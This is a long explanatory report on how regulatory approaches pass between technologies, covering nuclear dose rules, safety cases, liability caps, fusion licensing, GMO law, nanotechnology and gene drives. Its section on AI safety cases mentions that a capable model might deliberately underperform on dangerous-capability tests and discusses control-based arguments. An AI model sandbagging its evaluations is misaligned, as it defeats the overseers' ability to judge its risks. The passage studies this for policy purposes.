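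The NRC's risk estimate still uses a straight-line relationship between radiation dose and cancer risk. It calculated that 100 millirem a year would raise a person's lifetime risk of dying of cancer from 20 percent to 20.35 percent. Over 70 years that dose adds up to 7 rem, which implies an added risk of about 1 in 2,000 per rem.

In *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) blamed the way operators had applied the standards more than the standards themselves. It said companies had kept cutting tiny doses "without a reasonable stopping point". It expects the change to save the whole industry only about $9.5 million a year. Critics of the proposal told Pappas that doses near nuclear sites, now well below 25 millirem, might rise without the pressure to lower them. The Energy Department had already dropped ALARA ("as low as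 reasonably achievable") from its own rules in January 2026 without a direct replacement, according to the law firm Pillsbury. McDermott's *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (2026) reported in July that the NRC expected to finish its rule within months.

The model's opponents have had little support from either the evidence or the industry. Two large studies of radiation workers have so far found a linear link between dose and some cancers, even at low doses, according to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC’s proposed rule eliminating ALARA*. The nuclear industry's trade body accepts the model as the best current basis for protection, but not as the sole basis for decisions, according to World Nuclear News' *New approach to very low radiation doses needed, says nuclear industry* (2026).

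If the NRC abandoned the no-threshold model, the EPA's chemical guidelines would not automatically change, because they are a separate text with their own scientific justification. AI regulation has not adopted a similar approach. The European Union's AI Act relies on a threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk only if its developer used more than a set amount of computing power to train it.

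### Making operators argue for safety

A safety case is an operator's structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Under the older, prescriptive approach to regulating dangerous plants, officials write detailed requirements and inspectors check whether the plant meets them. Under a safety case, the operator must work out what could go wrong and how likely it is, describe the barriers against it, and argue that the remaining risk is low enough. The regulator then looks for flaws in the argument.

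Accounts of this spread usually start with British nuclear licensing. Parliament first required licences for civil reactors in 1959, two years after a fire at the Windscale reactor spread radioactive iodine across north-west England. It consolidated the system in the Nuclear Installations Act 1965. Inspectors attached conditions to each site's licence, and the operator had to justify the plant's design and operation in writing. Britain's early nuclear power stations varied considerably, which probably made a single detailed rulebook unattractive.

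The chemical industry came next. In June 1974 an explosion at a chemical works in Flixborough, Lincolnshire, killed 28 people, and the British government appointed a committee on major hazards. In July 1976 a plant near Seveso in northern Italy released a cloud containing dioxin over the surrounding towns. The European Community responded in 1982 with a directive on industrial accidents, which Britain put into effect in 1984. Operators of the most dangerous sites had to send the authorities a written safety report. Unlike nuclear operators, they didn't need a licence, and they could run the plant without waiting for anyone to approve the report.

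The disasters explain why governments acted when they did, but there is also evidence of a less obvious nuclear contribution. Britain's nuclear inspectors joined the new Health and Safety Executive in 1975, which put reactors and chemical works under the same regulator. The executive hired safety specialists from the UK Atomic Energy Authority to assess the dangers of the refineries and gas terminals around Canvey Island in Essex, and they published a pioneering numerical risk assessment in 1978. Regulation of the two industries also had a common influence. In 1972 an official committee under Lord Robens had criticised Britain's mass of detailed safety rules and recommended that companies take more responsibility for managing their own risks. That advice would have pushed chemical regulation towards something like a safety case even without nuclear power.

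The offshore oil industry came under this system only after explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea on 6 July 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found in his 1990 report that the existing offshore rules were too prescriptive. He recommended that every installation have a safety case, drawing on the regime for chemical sites on land. He also recommended moving offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive. The government accepted all 106 of his recommendations. The 1992 regulations were stricter than the chemical rules because an operator could not run a platform until the executive had accepted its safety case.

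This is close to the highest grade of evidence, because Cullen examined the onshore rules and recommended the same device, the safety case, for a different industry, and Britain adopted it. A later American disaster suggests that an accident alone would not have produced this result. In 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people and causing a vast oil spill. The presidential commission on the accident admired the British and Norwegian systems and recommended something similar for the United States. American regulators required companies to have a safety management programme, but not a safety case that the government had to accept. The United States had no offshore inspectors used to judging such arguments, whereas Britain had been training them for decades. However, Britain modelled its offshore rules directly on chemical regulation, so nuclear licensing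 was at most an indirect influence.

Britain's railways adopted safety cases in 1994 because the government was breaking up and privatising British Rail. A collision at Clapham Junction in London had killed 35 people in December 1988, but no single accident forced the change. Dozens of companies would share tracks, and ministers needed a way to make each of them show that it could operate safely alongside the others. The Health and Safety Executive, which advised on the reform, already had a suitable tool in the safety case. Each train operator submitted its safety case to the company that owned the track, which submitted its own to the executive. In 2006 Britain replaced the arrangement with safety certificates, partly to comply with a European directive.

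The best evidence that nuclear regulation directly influenced British safety law is the standard that a safety case has to meet. After an inquiry into a proposed reactor at Sizewell, the Health and Safety Executive published a paper in 1988 on how much risk from nuclear power stations people should tolerate. It described risks above one level as unacceptable and risks below a lower level as too small to worry about. Between the two levels, operators had to reduce risk as far as was reasonably practicable. In 2001 the executive applied the same framework to all the industries it regulated. The phrase "reasonably practicable" resembles the American ALARA principle, but it comes from older British law, and its usual interpretation comes from a 1949 court case about a coal mine.

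Safety cases have also failed badly. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who reviewed the accident, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the hazards that destroyed it. The people who wrote it assumed from the start that an aircraft with such a long record must be safe, and they treated the task as paperwork. Because the operator chooses the evidence and writes the argument, a safety case can easily become advocacy.

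### Safety cases for AI

In about 2024, researchers began adapting the safety case to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer et al., 2024) sets out four kinds of argument a developer might make. The simplest is that the model is not capable of causing a catastrophe. If the model is too capable for that argument, the developer can argue that its controls would stop the model from doing serious harm, or that the model will behave well even where it could do harm. The fourth kind relies on the judgement of other AI systems that have earned trust. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) notes that safety cases were already common in aviation and nuclear power. Britain's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, made safety cases a research programme and helped to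 write worked examples.

An argument from inability is roughly that a model cannot add much to the danger if it fails at the tasks a harm requires, even when skilled people try to get the best possible performance out of it. The developer names a harm, such as helping an unskilled person attack a computer network, breaks the attack into steps, and tests the model on tasks that represent each step. Every part of this argument can fail, because the tests may leave out a route to the harm, somebody may find a better way of prompting the model after release, and a sufficiently capable model might underperform on purpose.

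Engineers writing a safety case for an oil platform can draw on valve failure rates and well-understood physics. AI developers have nothing comparable for a model whose inner workings they only partly understand, and they may have to rewrite the safety case every few months. Supporters of safety cases reply that this uncertainty is a reason to use them, since a prescriptive rulebook would go out of date even faster.

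Some companies have adopted the idea. Google DeepMind's safety framework provides for a safety case review before the company releases a model that has reached certain dangerous capabilities. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies that sign it to report why they consider a model's risks acceptable, which is close to a safety case. The voluntary documents copied the idea directly from older industries, as the researchers said. Unlike the other steps in this history, neither a disaster nor a reorganisation of the industry prompted this one.

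AI developers have so far adopted safety cases more than the regulatory system around them. The British offshore regime has force because inspectors can reject an operator's argument and keep the platform shut, whereas a company that writes a voluntary safety case decides for itself whether the argument is good enough.

### Insuring against catastrophe

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited liability for nuclear accidents so that private companies would be willing to build reactors. A study for the Atomic Energy Commission that year estimated that the worst reactor accident might kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. Insurers would cover only about $60 million per reactor, and manufacturers were unwilling to build plants if a single accident could bankrupt them. Congress required operators of large reactors to buy all the insurance they could get, promised up to $500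 million more from the government, and limited everyone's total liability to the sum of the two.

In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's share with a pool funded by the industry. If an accident costs more than the insurance on the site, every company with a large reactor has to contribute, up to a fixed amount per reactor, so each operator has a financial interest in the safety of the others. The site insurance is now $500 million and the pool brings the total to about $16 billion. Liability is capped at that total, and Congress would have to decide whether to compensate any remaining victims. Critics call the cap a subsidy because the public bears any cost above it.

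The US law on liability for commercial space launches looks similar. Under 1988 amendments, a launch company must insure against the largest loss that the regulator considers probable, up to $500 million for claims by outsiders. The government may then pay up to $1.5 billion more, adjusted for inflation, if Congress provides the money. Beyond that, the company is liable again. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Liability Risk-Sharing Regime For U.S. Commercial Space Transportation* (2002) defended this arrangement partly by citing "considerable precedent" for government support of other industries, including nuclear power.

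That citation comes from the right agency, but it dates from 14 years after the launch law and concerns subsidy in general. The study named commercial aviation and semiconductors alongside nuclear power, and neither had a scheme like Price-Anderson. It is a political precedent, and it doesn't establish that Congress based the launch law's design on Price-Anderson.

The 1988 launch law resembles the nuclear scheme of 1957 in combining insurance with a government promise to cover larger losses. But by 1988 nuclear operators also had a pool, which the launch law lacks, and the launch law doesn't limit a company's total liability as Price-Anderson does. Congress renewed Price-Anderson in August 1988, three months before it passed the launch amendments, so its members had recently considered the nuclear scheme. They also had closer models. Congress had allowed NASA to insure and indemnify users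 of its space vehicles since 1979, and American launch companies were competing with foreign ones whose governments already covered large losses. An industry committee that advised the Federal Aviation Administration described the main purpose of the 1988 law as keeping the American industry competitive. The resemblance and a late citation suggest that the launch indemnity drew on Price-Anderson, but they don't prove it.

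Some proposals for AI liability and insurance are explicitly modeled on Price-Anderson. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Cristian Trout argued that developers of frontier models should be liable for events that cause a catastrophe or could easily have done so. Liability would be strict, so victims would not have to prove carelessness; exclusive, so only the developer would be liable; and capped. Developers would have to carry insurance, and Trout mainly hoped that insurers would act as a kind of private regulator, as nuclear insurers do when they inspect plants, model accidents and charge more for bad practice. In a second paper that year, he proposed that the government insure the risks no private company could cover and charge each developer a fee based on how dangerous experts judged its work to be. In 2025 the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also called for governments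 to make AI companies buy nuclear-style insurance.

One objection is that AI harms are harder to trace to a cause than those of a reactor accident, which happens at a known place and releases material that instruments can measure. If somebody uses an AI model to help design a weapon or break into a power grid, investigators may not know which model it was, whether a third party had altered it, or whether the attacker would have succeeded without it. Exclusive liability would spare victims from having to sort out the shares of the developer, the cloud provider and the application company, but they would still have to show that the model contributed to the harm.

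It is also hard to prove what caused a person's injury in nuclear cases. After the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, about 2,000 people sued over illnesses that they blamed on radiation. In 1996 a federal judge dismissed their claims because they could not show that they had received a large enough dose. The linear model can predict extra cancers in a population, but it can't identify which people's cancers were caused by radiation. Proving the cause would probably be harder with AI, somewhat harder for diffuse injuries and much harder for sudden ones.

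Another objection is that a limit on liability gives a company no financial reason to prevent the part of a loss above the cap. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argued in 2024 that the law should instead make AI developers pay for the risk of disasters too large to compensate, by awarding punitive damages in smaller cases that could have gone much worse. Pooling may also suit AI less well than nuclear power. Nuclear operators run dozens of broadly similar reactors and can spread a rare loss among many companies, while only a handful of firms build frontier models, and a single disaster might ruin several of them at once. These proposals remain academic and political arguments, which this report classes as citations by people outside government.

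### Fusion and the rules for reactors

Fusion would be an easy case if regulators simply followed precedent, because it is a nuclear technology for generating electricity and the NRC already had a full set of rules for nuclear power plants. The commission asserted its authority over commercial fusion in 2009 but told its staff to wait until the technology was closer to use. In 2019 Congress put fusion in the same category as advanced fission reactors and gave the NRC until the end of 2027 to write rules for both.

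In January 2023 the NRC's staff gave the commissioners three options for regulating fusion. The first was to apply the new framework for fission plants. The second was to use the agency's rules for byproduct material, which cover radioactive substances in hospitals, factories and laboratories. The third was a hybrid that would have started with the byproduct rules and moved the more hazardous designs to the reactor framework. On 13 April 2023 the commissioners chose the byproduct rules.

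They based the decision on physical differences between fission and fusion. Fission splits heavy atoms in a chain reaction that can sustain itself, so operators need a way to stop it, and the fuel then continues to produce enough heat to require emergency cooling. Fusion joins light atoms only under conditions that the machine has to actively maintain, so the reaction stops on its own if something fails. The machines in development contain no uranium or plutonium that could start a chain reaction, and they don't need active cooling after shutdown to contain their radioactive material. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Regulatory Framework for Fusion Machines* (2026), a proposed rule to put the decision into effect, estimates that a credible accident would expose a person outside the site to less than 1 rem.

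Fusion machines may hold large amounts of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, and their neutrons make the surrounding structure radioactive. These hazards are real, but holders of byproduct licences already deal with containment, shielding and waste. States that license byproduct material under agreements with the NRC had also overseen experimental fusion devices for more than 25 years. The commissioners therefore chose the byproduct rules over those for nuclear reactors, treating fusion machines as similar to particle accelerators. Congress confirmed this approach in July 2024, when it defined a fusion machine as a kind of accelerator for this purpose and replaced the words "fusion reactor" in the 2019 law.

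Fusion companies had lobbied for this result. They had good reason to fear the cost of reactor licensing, and fission regulation may have served as a warning to them. But the NRC's stated reasons would justify the same decision even if reactor licences were cheap, and Britain had similarly excluded fusion from nuclear site licensing in its Energy Act 2023. Crootof and Ard's test for analogies fits well here, since fusion and fission are both nuclear but differ in the characteristics that matter for reactor rules.

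Tennessee is already using the new route. Its rules for fusion machines, the first by any state, took effect on 9 June 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Tennessee becomes first US state to set up fusion regulations* (2026). The state has since licensed a project by the company Type One Energy at a former fossil-fuel power station, according to Nuclear Newswire's *Tennessee issues commercial fusion license to Type One Energy* (2026). The NRC's commissioners limited their decision to designs with the characteristics they had considered, and staff must bring the matter back to them if a future machine is much more hazardous. Fusion operators must still obey the NRC's general radiation standards, including its dose limits based on the linear no-threshold model.

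## Did the fight over nuclear power shape GMO rules, and did GMO rules shape those on nanotechnology?

Germany and Austria are the most likely places for nuclear disputes to have affected GMO rules. In both countries, the argument over genetic engineering began only a few years after bitter disputes about reactors, and opponents often compared it to nuclear power, although the two share no techniques.

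### What the Kalkar ruling required of parliament

In December 1972, German authorities granted the first permit for a fast-breeder reactor, a type that produces plutonium as it runs, at Kalkar near the Dutch border. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued. A regional appeal court thought plutonium was so dangerous that parliament should have set more specific criteria for such reactors than those in the Atomic Energy Act, and it referred the question to the country's highest court.

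In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the Federal Constitutional Court held that parliament itself must make the crucial decisions in fundamental areas, especially where they affect basic rights. Whether to allow nuclear power at all was such a decision because of its far-reaching effects on citizens' freedom and living conditions. Parliament had already made that decision by passing the Atomic Energy Act, which also covered breeder reactors, so the licensing rules stood. The court added that the constitution might oblige parliament to reconsider its decision if new developments cast doubt on it.

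The ruling also dealt with how safe a reactor had to be. The Act allowed a licence only if the operator took every precaution necessary in the light of current science and technology. The judges accepted this vague wording because a fixed standard would soon fall behind what engineers knew. They also accepted that no licensing law could rule out all future damage. An accident had to be as unlikely as possible, especially where the consequences would be worse, but citizens had to bear the residual risk. The reactor was finished in the 1980s but never went into operation.

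### The Kassel ruling on Hoechst's insulin plant

The chemical company Hoechst wanted to make human insulin in Frankfurt with genetically engineered bacteria. Environmental groups had already delayed the project once, which drew attention to the lack of binding rules for such plants, according to The Scientist's *Biotech Plant Draws Fire in Germany*. Hoechst's chairman called the delay "terrifying" and "ridiculous". Officials had approved the plant under the existing general law on industrial pollution.

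Local residents challenged the permits, and on 6 November 1989 the Higher Administrative Court of Hesse, in Kassel, ordered Hoechst to stop. According to the Los Angeles Times' *W. German Gene Plant Blocked*, published two days later, the court said nobody could build or run such a plant while parliament "does not specifically allow the use of gene technology". It found that neither the pollution law nor any other statute was enough to permit one.

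Both courts said that a technology with such wide consequences needs parliament's consent, so the Kassel judges probably had Kalkar in mind. But they might have ruled the same way without it, because the doctrine was older than the reactor case, and the Kalkar judges themselves called it established case law. Gloede and colleagues explain the Kassel ruling without referring to Kalkar, as a rigid use of that doctrine combined with a strong view of the state's duty to protect life and health. The two rulings may therefore have a common cause in German constitutional law.

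The Kassel court also went much further than the Kalkar court. In the reactor case, the question was whether parliament had specified enough in an existing statute. In Kassel there was no special statute, and the court treated parliament's silence as a prohibition. The law professors Wolfgang Vitzthum and Tatjana Geddert-Steinacher objected that this reversed the logic of a liberal constitution, under which bans need justifying, not the exercise of rights. Another group of legal scholars, led by Gerd Winter, welcomed this approach because they thought it recognised that society no longer accepts technical progress automatically and has to decide on it jointly.

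Gloede and colleagues found that by 1993 neither the courts nor most legal writers had taken as strict a view as the Kassel court. Had other courts agreed with it, the ruling would have set a powerful precedent, making every sufficiently worrying technology illegal in Germany until parliament permitted it. The Federal Constitutional Court took a milder view in its *Judgment of the First Senate of 24 November 2010*. It said that the legislature had a particular duty of care, including towards future generations, because science had not settled the long-term effects of genetic engineering. The court used that duty to uphold restrictions that parliament had chosen to pass, such as a public register of the fields where GMOs grow.

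### How nuclear was the Genetic Engineering Act?

Parliament passed the Genetic Engineering Act in the spring of 1990, and it took effect on 1 July. A parliamentary commission had recommended binding rules in January 1987. In January 1989, a federal government report, *Bericht des Bundesministers für Jugend, Familie, Frauen und Gesundheit über gesetzliche Regelungen* (Bundesregierung, 1989), called a statute indispensable because the existing guidelines, derived from the American NIH rules, did not legally bind industry, and because European directives were on the way. The government sent a draft to the upper house on 11 August 1989, almost three months before the Kassel court ruled, and state governments proposed a record 253 amendments. These dates don't support the claim in *Splicing genes, splitting society* (Gill, 1995), a study of German biotechnology regulation, that the government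 formulated its proposal when the court ruled.

The Kassel ruling sped up the legislation. It formally bound only the parties to the case, but companies and researchers feared it would stop all their work, and industry, which had earlier resisted a statute, now wanted one quickly. The lower house held its first reading nine days after the ruling, and the Act came into force half a year earlier than planned. Germany would almost certainly have passed a genetic engineering law without the ruling, though perhaps a more carefully drafted one. Gill blames the haste for inconsistencies within the Act and with the European directives.

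The Act's first paragraph, which reminded critics most of nuclear law, set two aims: to protect people and the environment from genetic engineering, and to create a legal framework for developing and promoting the technology. Environmental groups wanted the second aim removed. They said that among German laws on the environment and technology, only the Atomic Energy Act had ever promoted what it was supposed to control, and that nobody had thought of using the chemicals law to promote the chemical industry. In *Der Zweck im Gentechnikrecht*, a book on the purposes of genetic engineering laws, Vitzthum and Geddert-Steinacher (1990) record a similar complaint from a minister in North Rhine-Westphalia, who thought that having both aims would weaken the protective one.

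Supporters in industry and science defended the Genetic Engineering Act's promotional clause as a public signal that the technology mattered and had benefits. The drafters plausibly took the clause from the Atomic Energy Act, the only available model, but the main evidence for this is the resemblance that their opponents pointed out. The clause has had little practical effect. Rudolf Lukes, a law professor, told parliament that protection would take priority over promotion, as it had in nuclear law, and legal writers soon agreed that it did. In 2002 parliament replaced promotion with the orderly end of nuclear power as an aim of the Atomic Energy Act, but the Genetic Engineering Act still had its promotional clause when the Federal Constitutional Court examined the act in 2010.

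Nuclear law had a more lasting influence on how lawyers thought about risk. German courts distinguish between dangers, which the state must avert; less likely risks, against which it must take precautions; and residual risks, which the public has to accept. Gloede and colleagues trace these categories to Constitutional Court rulings, including the Kalkar ruling on a nuclear reactor, and use them to interpret the Genetic Engineering Act. The Act also requires precautions that match the current state of science and technology, the strict standard that the Kalkar judges had discussed. Lawyers thus used the reactor ruling as a legal precedent for regulating bacteria and plants.

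The scale fits organisms badly, however. Pollution law can set a limit below which an emission does no noticeable harm, and reactor law can rely on keeping dangerous material inside the building. But a living organism may multiply after it escapes, so even a small release may become a large problem, and containment can't be the safeguard when the release is deliberate. Parliament therefore required officials to assess each project separately.

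In other respects the Act departed from nuclear law. Regulators may refuse to license a reactor even if the applicant meets all the conditions. Gill notes that the Genetic Engineering Act gives regulators no such broad discretion, and applicants who meet its criteria are entitled to approval. The Act's system of plant permits came partly from the pollution law that the Kassel court had found insufficient. The Act also capped strict liability at 160 million marks. German laws on medicines and defective products had their own caps, but the country's nuclear operators had had unlimited liability since 1985.

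Gill also gives reasons to doubt that the nuclear conflict caused the one over genetic engineering, although opponents of genetic engineering drew parallels with nuclear energy. The German public paid little attention to genetic engineering until after 1982, following the birth of the country's first test-tube babies. The coalition that formed included churches, feminists worried about control over reproduction, and people who remembered Nazi eugenics. In Gill's account, officials in both disputes presented their decisions as purely legal and scientific and dismissed objectors as irrational, which made the objectors angrier. This way of governing may be another common cause of the two conflicts.

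### Austria's refusals

Austria built one nuclear power station, at Zwentendorf on the Danube, but never switched it on. In a referendum on 5 November 1978, 50.5 percent of voters rejected opening it. Parliament banned nuclear power the following month and put the ban into the constitution in 1999. Austria later became one of Europe's most determined opponents of GMOs. In April 1997, more than 1.2 million people, about a fifth of the electorate, signed a petition against genetically modified food, the release of GMOs and patents on living things.

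In *Keeping Technologies Out* (2015), the sociologist Ulrike Felt argued that Austrians came to see being able to decide to do without certain technologies as part of their national identity. In her account, this idea formed after 1978, as people retold the story of Zwentendorf, especially once the Chernobyl accident of 1986 seemed to prove the voters right, and as Austria campaigned against reactors in neighbouring countries. The dispute over GMOs then gave the country an opportunity to repeat the story of a small nation keeping out an unwanted technology. Felt drew on the history of both disputes and on discussions in which citizens compared nanotechnology with the earlier cases.

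Felt's point about timing is persuasive, because the referendum did not clearly express a national identity. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, so some people voted against him more than against the reactor. The narrow, partly accidental result became a source of pride only later. If she is right, a political decision can become a stronger precedent long after it is made, for reasons that had little to do with the decision itself.

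But Austria had other reasons to reject GMOs. Its farms were small, nearly a tenth of them were organic by the late 1990s, and it had almost no agricultural biotechnology industry to argue for GMOs. The *Kronen Zeitung*, a tabloid that roughly two in five adults read, campaigned for the petition. Austria had also joined the European Union only in January 1995, so a crop approved in Brussels could now be sold and grown in Austria even if Austrians objected. In early 1997, weeks after the EU approved an insect-resistant maize, the Austrian government banned it. Resentment of Brussels and the protection of small farms would explain much of this opposition even without the earlier fight over the Zwentendorf nuclear plant.

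Some countries that rely on nuclear power have also rejected GMOs, which further weakens the nuclear explanation. France gets most of its electricity from reactors and banned the cultivation of genetically modified maize in 2008. Hungary also relies heavily on nuclear power, and its 2011 constitution commits the country to agriculture free of GMOs. Zwentendorf probably affected how Austrians described their opposition to GMOs, and it may have made politicians more confident that Austria could refuse them, but there is no good evidence that Austria would have accepted GMOs without Zwentendorf.

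Austria's refusal did set something of a precedent for other GMO rules. The province of Upper Austria tried to ban GMOs throughout its territory, but lost in the European Court of Justice in 2007. Two years later, Austria led a group of governments that asked the EU to let each country decide whether to allow GMO crops to be grown. The EU changed the law to allow this in 2015, and more than half of its members then opted out of growing the one approved GMO crop.

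### The European GMO regime

The EU law that Austria was resisting was already among the strictest in the world. It defines a GMO by how it was made, as an organism whose genetic material has been altered in a way that does not happen through mating or natural recombination, however harmless the resulting trait. Anyone who wants to release or sell one needs approval first, based on a risk assessment for that particular organism. The 2001 directive on releases cites the precautionary principle, under which serious possible harm can justify restriction before the harm is proved. Since 2004 companies have had to label food made from GMOs even when no modified DNA is left in it, with an exemption for accidental traces of up to 0.9 percent per ingredient.

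The strictest period came before these rules were complete. Between 1998 and 2004 the EU approved no new GMOs, because several governments refused to vote for any until there were rules on labelling and tracing. Mad cow disease had already damaged trust in food regulators across Europe, which is a more immediate explanation for the halt than nuclear policy.

The EU is loosening its GMO rules for plants made with new genomic techniques, mainly gene editing. In December 2025 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member governments agreed to divide these plants into two categories. Plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced would be exempt from most of the GMO rules, including approval and food labelling, though seed bags would still carry a label. All other edited plants would remain under the GMO rules, as would any that tolerate herbicides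 or produce a known insecticide. The agreement went to Parliament and the governments for formal approval in 2026, and the new rules would apply two years later. Austria and Hungary were among the governments that opposed it.

The agreement partly abandons the idea that the method alone should trigger regulation. It still uses that idea to sort plants, because developers must show that an edited plant belongs in the more lightly regulated category.

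### Nanotechnology and the fear of another GMO dispute

By the time nanotechnology became a political subject, around 2003, governments and companies in several countries saw genetically modified food as a disaster they did not want to repeat. Vicki Colvin raised this concern early, in a warning to Congress that year. In their article on the lessons of technology regulation, Marchant, Sylvester and Abbott described the GMO dispute as one in which regulators lost public confidence, and Europe and the United States adopted rules so different that they led to a trade conflict. They wanted nanotechnology regulators to avoid both problems.

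Some governments acted on this kind of advice. In June 2003, the same month that Britain began a national public debate on modified crops, British ministers asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology. Their 2004 report recommended that public discussion start before opinions hardened, and the government paid for a series of such discussions. The US Congress passed a nanotechnology research law in December 2003, eight months after Colvin testified. It called for research on social and ethical questions, and for public input through citizens' panels and similar events. These are fairly good examples of a warning case influencing policy, although they affected research programmes and public relations more than product rules.

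Companies drew different conclusions from the controversy over GM food about how open to be about nanotechnology. In 2007, DuPont, a chemical company that also owned a large business in modified seeds, and the campaign group Environmental Defense jointly published a voluntary method for assessing the risks of nanomaterials. Food companies mostly kept quiet. A House of Lords committee reported in 2010 that the food industry was unwilling to talk about its nanotechnology research because it feared a reaction like the one to GM food. The committee thought that this secrecy might well provoke such a reaction.

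Europe kept nanomaterials under its general chemicals regulation, which suggests that GMO law was not its model. Following that model would have meant a separate law that covered anything made with nanotechnology, required approval for each product, and perhaps began with a moratorium like the one the ETC Group demanded in 2003. Europe instead amended the annexes of its chemicals regulation in 2018 to require specific data on nanomaterials. In 2010 a committee of the European Parliament tried to ban nanosilver and certain carbon nanotubes from electronic equipment, but the final law left the ban out. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency used its existing powers over chemicals and in 2017 required companies to report once on the nanomaterials they made.

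The exceptions are in products that people eat or put on their skin. Since 2013, cosmetics sold in the EU have had to show the word "nano" in brackets after each nanomaterial in the ingredient list, and a similar rule for food took effect in 2014. Food containing engineered nanomaterials also generally needs approval as a novel food. These rules look more like the GMO regime, since they single out a technology and let consumers avoid it. The members of the European Parliament who wanted them were also familiar with GMO labels. But the EU requires labels for allergens, sweeteners and irradiated ingredients too, so the resemblance isn't strong evidence of copying.

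Officials may have heeded the warning and deliberately avoided a second GMO regime, but the public never put them under comparable pressure. In a 2010 European survey, only 46 percent of people had heard of nanotechnology, compared with 84 percent for genetically modified food. No counterpart to the large seed companies was trying to sell an unpopular nanotechnology product to every supermarket. The materials also differ, because GMOs can reproduce, which had troubled German lawyers in 1990. Nanoparticles can be toxic and may persist in the environment for a long time, but they do not reproduce, so a law based on quantities and exposure suits them much better than it suits living organisms.

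## How did one biodiversity treaty come to address gene drives and climate engineering?

Regulators of modified crops try to stop new genes from escaping into wild plants. A gene drive works only if it spreads through a wild population, so rules that rely on containment are poorly suited to gene drives.

### How a gene drive spreads

Most animals carry two copies of each gene and pass on one at random, so an animal with a single copy of a new gene gives it to about half of its offspring. A typical engineered gene drive raises that share by carrying the instructions for CRISPR. In the cells that produce eggs and sperm, CRISPR cuts the partner chromosome at the spot where the drive would sit, and the cell repairs the break by copying the drive into it. Those cells then hold two copies of the drive. More than 90 percent of offspring can inherit it, according to GeneBites' *Decoding Life* (2026),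 an account of a gene-drive mosquito that Tanzanian scientists built to fight malaria.

Suppose a release brings the drive to 1 percent of the copies of a gene in a mosquito population. The insects mate at random, and a mosquito with one copy passes the drive to 95 percent of its offspring. If p is the drive's share of the gene copies in one generation, its share in the next is p + 0.9p(1 − p). At first the share almost doubles each generation, from 1 percent to 1.9, 3.6, 6.7 and then 12 percent. It reaches 22 percent in the fifth generation, 58 percent in the seventh and 99 percent in the tenth, perhaps a year after the release. An ordinary gene with no effect on survival would still be at about 1 percent.

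The formula assumes that the drive does not harm its carriers and that no mosquito has a mutation that stops CRISPR from cutting. Either assumption could be wrong in the wild, and some drives are designed to harm their carriers. In September 2018, researchers at Imperial College London reported that a drive had wiped out caged mosquito populations within 7 to 11 generations by sterilising females with two copies of it. Mosquitoes could carry such a drive across a border without anybody shipping it, so neighbouring countries have an interest in any decision to release it.

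### Requests to wait

Governments have mostly discussed this problem under the Convention on Biological Diversity. The treaty has 196 parties, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 16–19 February 2026* (2026), though the United States is not one of them. The parties meet about every two years and normally decide by consensus. The treaty is binding, but their decisions on particular technologies are not. The verbs in those decisions therefore mainly show how much pressure the parties were willing to put on one another.

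The convention's members addressed sterile seeds before gene drives or climate engineering. In 1998 an American seed company and the US Department of Agriculture patented a way to make crops produce seeds that will not grow, which would force farmers to buy new seed every year. In May 2000 the members adopted a decision that "recommends" that governments not approve such crops for field tests until there are enough data to justify the tests. No company has brought the seeds to market, but the decision deserves limited credit because Monsanto had already publicly renounced the technology in October 1999.

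In May 2008 the treaty's members took up ocean fertilisation. Several companies planned to scatter iron at sea to grow plankton that would absorb carbon dioxide, and then to sell carbon credits. This time the decision "requests" members to ensure that no such activity takes place until it has an adequate scientific basis and a global system exists to control it. The members exempted small scientific studies in coastal waters.

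In January 2009 a German and Indian expedition was about to fertilise a patch of the Southern Ocean, far from any coast, when Germany's environment ministry objected, citing the 2008 decision. The research ministry suspended the experiment, but let it go ahead about two weeks later, after reviewers judged the environmental risk to be small.

In October 2010, the convention's members extended the idea to all climate-related geoengineering that might affect biodiversity, including proposals to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. Under the key paragraph, governments are to "ensure" that no such activity takes place until certain conditions are met. But the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Climate-related Geoengineering and Biodiversity* includes this paragraph in a long list of guidance that the conference only "invites" governments to "consider", according to national circumstances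 and priorities.

Campaigners such as the ETC Group call the ocean fertilisation decision a "de facto moratorium", and often use similar words for the one on geoengineering. Both decisions are requests for a temporary halt, though neither contains the word "moratorium". Members reaffirmed the geoengineering paragraph in 2012, in a sentence that the convention's database labels "informational" (the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Climate-related geoengineering*). They also asked one another what they had done to carry it out, but by 2016 "very few Parties" had replied, according to a later decision of the Convention on Biological Diversity.

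The paragraph has still been useful to governments that wanted to act. Mexico cited the convention's moratorium in January 2023 when it announced that it would prohibit solar geoengineering experiments, after an American start-up had released balloons of sulphur dioxide there. In 2024 the convention's members urged governments to implement the decisions on geoengineering and ocean fertilisation, according to the ETC Group (2024).

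The treaty's member governments adopted a decision on gene drives in November 2018, at a meeting in Egypt. Campaigners had asked for a moratorium on releases, but many African governments did not want one, since their countries have most of the world's malaria. The decision "calls upon" governments to take a precautionary approach and to consider releasing gene-drive organisms only when three conditions are met. The risks of that particular release must have been assessed, measures must be in place to limit the harm, and, where appropriate, the indigenous peoples and local communities who might be affected must have been asked for their consent. IP-Watch (2018) reported that groups that had campaigned for a moratorium praised the decision. Researchers could welcome it too, because it left each government free to approve a release.

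### What later decisions took from earlier ones

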